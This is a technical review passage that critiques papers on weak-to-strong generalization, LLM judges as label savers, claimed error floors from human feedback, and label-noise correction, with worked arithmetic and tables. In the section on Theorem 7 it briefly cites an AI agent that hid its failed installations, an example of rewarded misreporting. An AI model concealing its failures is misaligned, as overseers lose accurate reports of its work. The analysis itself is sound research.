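*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to all Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and KL divergence. This covers classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Most model classes used in practice aren't convex, because the average of two neural networks is usually not a network of the same form. For these, the paper studies students that average the predictions of k models, and proves a similar bound with an extra error that shrinks to zero as k grows.

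### How many true labels a judge can save

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model is right, and has a few true labels and any number of verdicts from a judge. The verdicts alone may be biased. To remove the bias, the developer can take the judge's average score over all answers and add the average difference between true and judged scores on the answers that have both. Dorner and colleagues study the best weighted combination of this estimate with the plain average of the true labels. Compared with using true labels alone, it increases the effective number of true labels by a factor of at most

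1/(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between true and judged scores. They prove that no unbiased estimate can do better if both kinds of score are yes-or-no, the answers are a random sample and the developer uses nothing but the scores.

Their main result is that r² is at most one half, and the factor therefore at most 2, if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. Suppose a model gets 900 of every 1,000 answers right, and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. The most useful judge with this error rate rejects all 100 wrong answers, along with 100 right ones. The developer can learn from unlimited verdicts that the judge rejects 20% of answers, but needs true labels to learn what share of those are wrong. Half of them are, so the variance among rejected answers is 0.25, the highest possible. The variance per true label falls from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2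 × 0.25 = 0.05, so 1,000 true labels give as precise an estimate as 1,800 would without the judge. If the model and the judge have equal error rates, the factor approaches 2 as those rates fall toward zero.

A judge that passed every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no labels. So high agreement with experts, which developers often report for their judges, doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any labels.

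The limit is much stricter than the rate at which noisy labels can replace clean ones in the work of Cai and Wei, who assumed that the noise never changes the best prediction. Dorner and colleagues assume nothing about how the judge errs, so the developer has to measure the judge's bias again for every model.

They tested the limit by computing the largest possible factor from the correlations in real data. On MMLU, leading models of 2024 judged one another and weaker models. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers and GPT-4 acted as the judge, the factor sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of yes or no raised the factor slightly. With probabilities, it slightly exceeded 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model 5 points less accurate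 than itself, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the limit on the saving rises to 2/ε, so a tenfold saving requires a judge with at most a fifth of the model's mistakes. Such a judge is plausible where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised one. The theorem also doesn't cover sampling separately from different groups of questions, but in the experiments this rarely raised the saving above a factor of 2.

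## Testing a claimed error floor in proof and in experiment

In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) claims to prove that human feedback imposes an error floor on every learner, and reports experiments in support. If such a floor exists, larger models and more ratings can lower the error only up to a point. The paper appeared at an IEEE conference in May 2026.

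### The claim and its premises

The model has a true target Y and a human signal S. Assumption 1 is that the learner gets information about Y only through S. Roughly, the channel is sufficient if S keeps all the information about Y. According to the main theorem, if the channel isn't sufficient, any learner that depends on it has an excess risk above some positive constant, regardless of the learner's size or how much data it has. Rodriguez Dominguez divides this constant into three parts: annotation noise, preference distortion (raters' systematic tastes) and semantic compression (what people can't express in language).

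The paper derives the floor in six frameworks: operator theory, PAC-Bayes bounds, information theory, causal inference, category theory and an analysis of RLHF. These derivations provide less support than six independent proofs would, because Assumption 3 of the general theorem already posits a positive gap between the true risk that training on human feedback leads to and the lowest true risk available. The theorem's conclusion, that excess risk has a positive floor, is nearly the same statement.

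The gap also depends by definition on a model class and a training loss, so it can come from the learner instead of the feedback. Long and Servedio's booster has such a gap on its four examples, while a decision tree learns them perfectly from the same labels. A lower bound that covers every learner has to follow from the feedback alone.

The claim is false without Assumption 3, because annotation noise doesn't always add to the error floor. For example, a label flipped with probability 0.2 isn't sufficient for the target, since it leaves the truth uncertain, but such flips only increase the number of samples needed.

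### Where the separate proofs go wrong

The information-theoretic version uses rate–distortion theory, which gives the lowest possible average error for someone who receives a limited number of bits about each target. Rodriguez Dominguez sets that limit to the information in one human label. For a yes-or-no target with equally likely answers and a flip rate of 0.2, one label carries 0.28 bits, and the rate–distortion formula gives a minimum error of exactly 20%. This minimum is correct for someone who guesses each target from a single label, but 21 labels of the same fact reduce the error to 0.1%. The number of bits per label limits how fast a learner can learn, but not the accuracy it can eventually reach.

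The same mistake affects Proposition 1, which covers adding a non-human signal. The proposition implies that any signal with new information about the target strictly lowers the floor if the rate–distortion function is strictly decreasing. Suppose human labels merge classes B and C and also confuse A with the merged class 10% of the time. A machine that reports the merged classes without errors adds information to each label, and the rate–distortion function for three equally likely classes is strictly decreasing. But neither source separates B from C, so the lowest average error stays at one third.

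Theorem 7 concerns RLHF. It writes the utility that raters reward as the true utility plus a bias,

U_H(π) = U(π) + B(π),

where π is a policy. The theorem claims that if B isn't constant, and under some technical conditions, the policy with the highest U_H always has a lower true utility than the best policy. Suppose the bias equals the true utility. Then U_H is 2U, the bias isn't constant, and the same policy is best under both. The theorem also fails for any bias too small to change the winner. If two answers are worth 10 and 7 and raters add 2 to the longer, worse one, the better answer still wins by 10 to 9.

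The error in the proof is an appeal to symmetry. Write π* for the best policy and π_H for the one that raters reward most. Since π_H has the highest U_H,

U(π*) − U(π_H) ≤ B(π_H) − B(π*).

This is an upper bound on the harm and does not imply a positive lower bound. If raters add 4 to the worse answer instead of 2, that answer wins by 11 to 10 and the loss is 3, within the bound of 4. Biases that change the winner do occur, as with the agent that hid its failed installations. Even then, Theorem 7 describes only a learner that maximises the biased utility, and a learner that knows the bias can subtract it.

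The causal version comes closest to a valid result. If two targets produce the same feedback on some set of examples, the two-target argument gives an error floor. The proof instead uses the error of the best classifier, min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two labels. That is a Bayes risk, not an excess risk, so it would remain even with perfect feedback. The category-theory version also amounts to a two-target argument. If two tasks look the same to people but have different true values, a predictor that gives both the same value is off by at least half the difference on one of them.

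Feedback that fails to distinguish between different targets can create an error floor for every model class, and an independent signal that distinguishes them can remove it. Neither conclusion implies that human feedback has this defect. Showing that would require identifying two targets that require different predictions and demonstrating that people give the same feedback for both.

### What the experiments measured

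Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small language models to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred. The "hybrid" method averaged each model's score with a score from TinyLlama, another small language model, which rated an answer by how probable its text was. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs on which each method agreed with the recorded preference, by number of training examples.

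| Model and method | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, human labels only | 37.3 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 43.7 |
| BERT-tiny, hybrid | 41.1 | 40.9 | 42.7 | 46.1 |
| DistilRoBERTa, human labels only | 35.5 | 40.6 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| DistilRoBERTa, hybrid | 39.5 | 40.9 | 43.0 | 44.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, human labels only | 34.9 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 45.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, hybrid | 38.4 | 40.9 | 42.8 | 46.5 |

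Every result is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. With the default test set of 300 pairs, chance alone can't plausibly explain RoBERTa-base's 34.9% at 2,000 examples. Reversing all of its answers would raise its accuracy to 65.1%. A sign error or a mismatch between the training and test data seems a likelier cause than a lack of information in the labels.

Human-only accuracy also keeps improving, whereas an error floor would make it level off. It rises by 6 to 11 points between 2,000 and 16,000 examples, and the only dip is a small one for DistilRoBERTa. Rodriguez Dominguez writes that the hybrid matches or exceeds human-only training at every size, but human-only training is ahead by 0.2 to 1.6 points for all three models at 8,000 examples. The hybrid leads by 0.6 to 2.4 points at 16,000. With 300 test pairs, the 95% margin of error on a single accuracy is almost 6 points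 either way, so these leads are weak evidence for either method.

Two other results suggest that the models learned little from the labels. When Rodriguez Dominguez flipped 40% of the training labels, BERT-tiny's accuracy fell only from 39.9% to 38.9%. In a separate experiment with 1,000 training pairs, RoBERTa-base scored 44.1%, 9 points higher than it did with 2,000 pairs in the table.

Even a flat curve at a plausible level wouldn't have shown the claimed floor, because the test labels are also human preferences. The experiment measures agreement with raters, but the theorem is about a truth that raters fail to convey.

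A synthetic experiment had a known target. The learner's pairwise accuracy was 49.3% with only the human signal and 51.0% with only the auxiliary signal. Since the learner did no better than guessing even without the human signal, its failure can't be attributed to that signal. The paper's measure of alignment error rose from 0.33 to 5.20 as the weight on the human signal increased. But the distance between two reward functions may grow just because one of them assigns larger values, without changing which options it favors.

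The result that looks clearest comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect solution. The auxiliary signal was 1 for the correct solution and 0 for the incorrect one, so it directly revealed which solution was correct.

| Weight on the human score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 98.3% |
| 0.75 | 86.8% |
| 1 | 69.6% |

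These figures follow from how strongly the human score favours wrong solutions. With a weight of 0.5, the mixture picks the wrong solution only if its human score is higher by more than 1. With 0.75, a difference of more than one third is enough. The table therefore shows that the human score favours the wrong solution in 30.4% of pairs, by more than one third in 13.2% and by more than 1 in 1.7%. An answer key can thus outweigh a mediocre human score, but a single accuracy for one trained scorer can't show whether more human labels would have improved that score.

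On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the auxiliary signal was again correctness. Used alone, it scored 100%, but the hybrid scored 48.1%, the same as the human-only model, so the correctness signal evidently had no effect on the hybrid's choices. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to how the experiment rescaled scores within each batch. Rescaling could have this effect if the right and wrong programs were in separate batches, since correctness would then be constant within each. If they shared a batch, the rescaled signal would be about +1 for right programs and −1 for wrong ones, and with normally distributed, unrelated human scores, the hybrid would pick the right program about 92% of the time. The human-only score also stayed at 48.1% when 20% or 40% of the human labels were flipped.

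### A floor with a complete proof

A language model that labels data from written instructions gives a cleaner example of a floor. In *NL-PAC*, Anahtarci (2026) considers instructions that can be read in more than one way. Suppose the instruction is to label each comment "toxic" or "safe", and a comment reads "That was a brilliant move, genius". The comment is toxic if sarcastic attacks count, but safe if only literal insults do. The labelling model behaves the same way whichever reading the designer intended, so its labels contain no information about which one is right.

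Anahtarci calls a label admissible for an input if the labelling model gives it a probability of at least τ, where τ is below one half. With τ = 0.3, a comment that the model labels toxic 60% of the time and safe 40% of the time has two admissible labels. At 80% and 20%, it has one. Let D be the share of inputs with at least two admissible labels. If the true target may assign any admissible label to each input, every learner has a worst-case risk of at least D/2, whatever the sample size or model class. The proof reuses the two-target argument. The best strategy ignores the data and picks at random among the admissible labels. Where three labels are admissible, this strategy is wrong two thirds of the time, so the exact floor is higher than D/2 when many inputs have three or more.

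An auditor can measure D, unlike the gap in Assumption 3, and needs no true labels to do so. Suppose 300 of 1,000 fresh inputs have two admissible labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, D is then at least 26% with 95% confidence, so the floor is at least 13%.

Anahtarci audited a small, fixed version of the language model Qwen 2.5, with prompts chosen in advance. One prompt gave a positive floor, but a paraphrase of it gave zero. Control prompts that stated the rule exactly also gave zero, which shows that the method does not always find a floor. The positive result is narrow, as the paraphrase shows, and applies only to one model, one prompt, one threshold and one distribution of inputs.

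The weak point is inferring that an instruction is ambiguous from the model's label probabilities. A model may split its probability between two labels because it finds the question hard, even if the instruction has only one sensible reading. The theorem also allows the target's policy on sarcasm to change at every input, whereas people's readings are consistent from one comment to the next. Anahtarci tested whether the floor carried over to two specific readings of the instruction, but those readings failed the required condition on held-out data. So the audit doesn't establish that people would find the task ambiguous. Where the ambiguity is real, as with sarcasm, the floor no longer applies to a learner that can ask the designer which reading is correct.

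### What a sound test needs

Each weakness in the preference experiments points to something that a test of a claimed floor should include.

| Requirement | What could look like a floor without it |
|---|---|
| A known target | Disagreement with raters who may themselves be wrong |
| A known channel | A sample-size penalty, or errors of a different kind from those in the theory |
| Growing samples | An error that is still falling slowly |
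| Several model classes and losses | A failure of one method |
| Clean test labels | Mistakes in the answer key |

Noisy test labels can create an apparent floor on their own. Suppose 10% of yes-or-no test labels are flipped at random and a model is right 95% of the time. It gets credit when it is right and the label is too, and also when both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

If 10% of binary test labels are flipped at random, a model with a true accuracy of 95% has a measured accuracy of 86%, and even a perfect model would score only 90%. For a flip rate σ and true accuracy a, measured accuracy is σ + (1 − 2σ)a, so an experimenter who knows σ can solve for a. Random flips keep models in the right order but shrink the differences between them. A model with a true accuracy of 99% would score 89.2%, so its 4-point lead over the first model would shrink to 3.2 points.

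Systematic errors in the test labels can reverse the ranking of models, as with Dorner and colleagues' judge. If annotators always misdiagnose the same 10% of patients, a model that copies the annotators scores 100%, while a model that is always right scores 90%. The experimenter then needs true labels for at least some of those patients.

A penalty that more data would remove can also look like a floor if the experiment doesn't increase the sample size enough. If excess risk falls as 1/√n, doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 labels reduces it from 1% to 0.7%. A test set of 10,000 examples measures an error rate near 10% only to within about 0.6 points, so the curve would look flat. With 1,000,000 labels, the excess risk would be 0.1% and the improvement would be visible. It helps to calculate the expected floor from the channel beforehand, so that the experiment tests a specific number.

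For a demonstration with a known answer, an experimenter could take correctly labelled photographs of three equally common classes, A, B and C, and train several kinds of model on altered copies of the labels:

1. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the error of a suitable method should approach the error with clean labels as the sample grows.
2. With B and C merged, the experimenter should score each model against two answer keys, the original one and one with B and C exchanged. The two error rates must add up to at least two thirds, because every photograph of B or C counts as wrong under at least one key.
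3. With some correct labels for B and C added to the merged ones, the error under the original key should fall again.

The second answer key is necessary because a model that happened to guess the names of B and C correctly would show no error floor under the original key alone. But the result in step 2 follows from arithmetic and would hold for any predictor. An experiment should instead test the premise that two different targets produce the same feedback, which is the uncertain part of a claim about real feedback.

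To test a claimed error floor with human raters, an experimenter can collect pairs of answers whose true quality is known and check whether the ratings distinguish them. Suppose raters prefer the correct solution in 52% of difficult pairs. If their errors are independent and equally likely for every pair, the flip rate is 0.48, so learning takes about 625 times as many comparisons as it would with error-free ratings, but there is no floor. At exactly 50%, comparisons of such pairs carry no information about which solution is correct. Distinguishing 52% from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 pairs. An overall rate of 52% could also hide a group of pairs on which raters are usually wrong, so the experimenter would need to check different kinds of problem separately.

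### The feedback–truth gap

Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, claim that a learner inevitably favours feedback over truth if it absorbs feedback faster than it can evaluate the task's structure. They studied neural networks, people's choices and recordings of brain activity.

Their mathematical model has a fast estimate that follows noisy feedback and a slow estimate that follows the true state. After the true state changes by an amount Δ, they give the gap between the two as

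gap(t) = Δ·(e^(−α_slow·t) − e^(−α_fast·t)),

where α_slow and α_fast are the rates at which the estimates adjust. The gap is positive at every later time if the fast rate is higher, and this is the sense in which they call it inevitable. But it also goes to zero. With Δ = 1, a slow rate of 0.02 and a fast rate ten times as high, it peaks at about 0.70 after 13 steps and is below 0.02 after 200.

The model has two further problems as an account of learning from imperfect feedback. Its slow estimate receives the true state directly, which a learner with only noisy feedback never does. The amount of noise also doesn't appear in the formula, so the model predicts the same gap with perfect feedback, but in the network experiments the gap disappeared when all the labels were correct.

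For the networks, Schonfeld and Wisnia defined the gap as accuracy on the training labels minus accuracy on validation data with correct labels. Their main benchmark covered 30 datasets and 2,700 training runs. They also compared four methods on 30 datasets after replacing 40% of the training labels with random ones. The table gives medians over the datasets, except for the middle column.

| Training method | Average positive gap | Datasets with a measurable gap | Validation accuracy |
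|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense network | 0.121 | 73% | 64.6% |
| Correction for a known or estimated channel | 0.009 | 57% | 70.5% |
| Sparse network with a shortcut | 0.000 | 30% | 77.0% |
| Co-teaching | 0.000 | 23% | 80.6% |

Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, and each selects the examples with the most plausible labels for the other. The sparse network has fewer connections for storing individual labels. All four methods had labels with the same kind and rate of noise, yet their median accuracies differ by up to 16 points, so most of the dense network's additional errors can't come from a lack of information in the labels. These errors are consistent with memorisation, in which a network reproduces its training labels, including the wrong ones, and becomes less accurate on new cases. A comparison across noise rates is also consistent with memorisation, since the sparse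 network beat the dense one on 93% of datasets with 40% noise but on only 57% with clean labels.

Schonfeld and Wisnia take the remaining gaps as evidence that no method eliminates the problem. But the median gap is zero for two of the methods, and a gap of this kind isn't the same as excess risk. A network that always gives the same answer would have almost no gap and very poor accuracy. They found a milder version of this, in which the sparse network with the smallest gap wasn't the most accurate.

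The behavioural data came from 292 people who chose repeatedly between two options. One option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and these probabilities switched several times per session. Here the gap was the share of choices that were rewarded minus the share that were for the better option. It rose after each switch and mostly disappeared within 15 to 20 choices, and 99.3% of participants returned to reliably choosing the better option.

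Much of that rise follows from the definition. If someone picks the better option with probability c, the expected share of rewarded choices is 0.25 + 0.5c, so the expected gap is 0.25 − 0.5c. The gap therefore rises by half the drop in correct choices. If someone goes from 90% correct before the change to 20% just after it, the gap rises by 35 points. Even an ideal learner would show a rise, because nobody can notice the change before seeing some results. This delay comes from limited data and ends as more feedback arrives.

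Schonfeld and Wisnia also conclude that people with larger gaps recovered faster. But they plot a correlation of +0.20 between gap size and the number of choices needed to recover, which at face value means that people with larger gaps recovered more slowly.

The brain recordings came from 25 people in two similar tasks, one with rewards and one with punishments. Schonfeld and Wisnia couldn't recover the objectively correct option from the recordings, so they used each person's expectation of being correct as the "truth". The gap in these data is between feedback and expectation, so it can't measure error on a true target.

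Their summary score also overstates how universal the gap is, because it averages the positive differences and counts negative ones as zero. Someone whose differences varied randomly around zero would still get a positive score. Every participant in the brain study had a gap by this score. When the researchers kept the negative values and compared how accurately the recordings predicted feedback and expectation, the average difference was 0.006 in the reward task and 0.038 in the punishment task. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

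### Correction with the true channel

When a method that corrects for label noise performs badly, a common explanation is that it used the wrong noise channel. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* by giving the method the true channel. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial label errors.

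The method, forward correction, has the same name as the reward correction of Cai and colleagues but works differently. The network outputs probabilities for the true classes. Multiplying them by the channel gives probabilities for the recorded labels, and training maximizes the probability of the labels that annotators recorded. Unlike the corrected loss of van Rooyen and Williamson, forward correction doesn't require inverting the channel during training. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and an invertible channel, it finds the true class probabilities.

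In runs of 800 passes through the data, accuracy on test images rose early and then fell until it was no better than with uncorrected training. Feng and colleagues describe this as strictly a finite-sample phenomenon. The early peak supports their view, because it shows that the same labels contained enough information for the network to reach at least that accuracy.

In the introduction's medical example, with a flip rate of 0.2 and a predicted probability p of illness, the corrected loss for a record of "ill" is −ln(0.2 + 0.6p). If 74% of a large group's records are "ill" and the network must make one prediction for the whole group, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.9, the true share. But if the network can make a separate prediction for each patient, the loss is lowest at p = 1 for every "ill" record and p = 0 for every "well" record. The network then reproduces the records, including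 their mistakes, just as it would without the correction.

With other channels, fitting each label separately can turn correct labels into wrong predictions. In an example from Feng and colleagues, annotators record 45% of birds and 40% of dogs as dogs. A "dog" label is then most probable when the true class is bird, so a network that fits each label perfectly calls a correctly labelled dog a bird. In practice, the network may never reach that fit. Once it is nearly certain of the recorded label, the training signal becomes so weak that the network can keep predicting that label even if another answer would have a lower loss.

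Their formal analysis assumes that every possible image occurs in the training set exactly once. It therefore describes well how a network memorises, but it does not prove a result about accuracy on new images, which depends on how the network generalises.

Feng and colleagues then tried to prevent the memorisation by using an image encoder trained without labels and adding Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at four noise rates. The row for forward correction alone is for an earlier published method, not the 800-pass runs.

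| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.8 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 42.7 |
| Forward correction alone | 86.8 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
| With Mixup and a fixed pretrained encoder | 88.1 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 82.5 |
| With Mixup and further training of the encoder | 95.6 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 68.5 |
| DivideMix | 96.1 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 76.0 |

DivideMix tries to identify the wrong labels and treats those images as unlabelled. At every noise rate, some method does much better than uncorrected training, so the errors of uncorrected training aren't a floor. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the correction, because the encoder and Mixup help too. Good features may account for much of it, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with human labels. The fixed encoder can also reduce accuracy. On Clothing1M, a set of shop photographs with naturally noisy labels,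 it reached 61.9% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for uncorrected training.

The last column shows why the channel must be described exactly. Feng and colleagues write that symmetric noise moves a label to one of the other classes. With ten classes and a noise rate of 90%, each label would then have a 10% probability whatever the image showed. The labels would carry no information, and an accuracy of 82.5% would be practically impossible. Presumably the random replacement could also be the original class, in which case 19% of labels would be correct and each wrong class would have a 9% probability.

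They also varied the number of labels per image from one to ten. The accuracy of the corrected method rose steadily and approached that of an ideal method that discards every wrong label. The extra labels help here because a network can't fit ten conflicting labels of one image by giving one answer with certainty. More labels of the same kind wouldn't have helped if the channel had made different classes look the same.

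Feng and colleagues nevertheless present lost information as the final part of their explanation, arguing that a noisy label carries less information than a clean one. This is true and explains why the network needs more labels, but not why accuracy falls during training, since the labels don't change.

With symmetric noise, a developer can detect a fall in the network's true accuracy without any clean labels. As long as the right class remains the most common label, the network's expected accuracy on noisy labels it hasn't trained on rises and falls with its true accuracy. The developer can therefore set some noisy labels aside and keep the version of the network that agrees with them most often.
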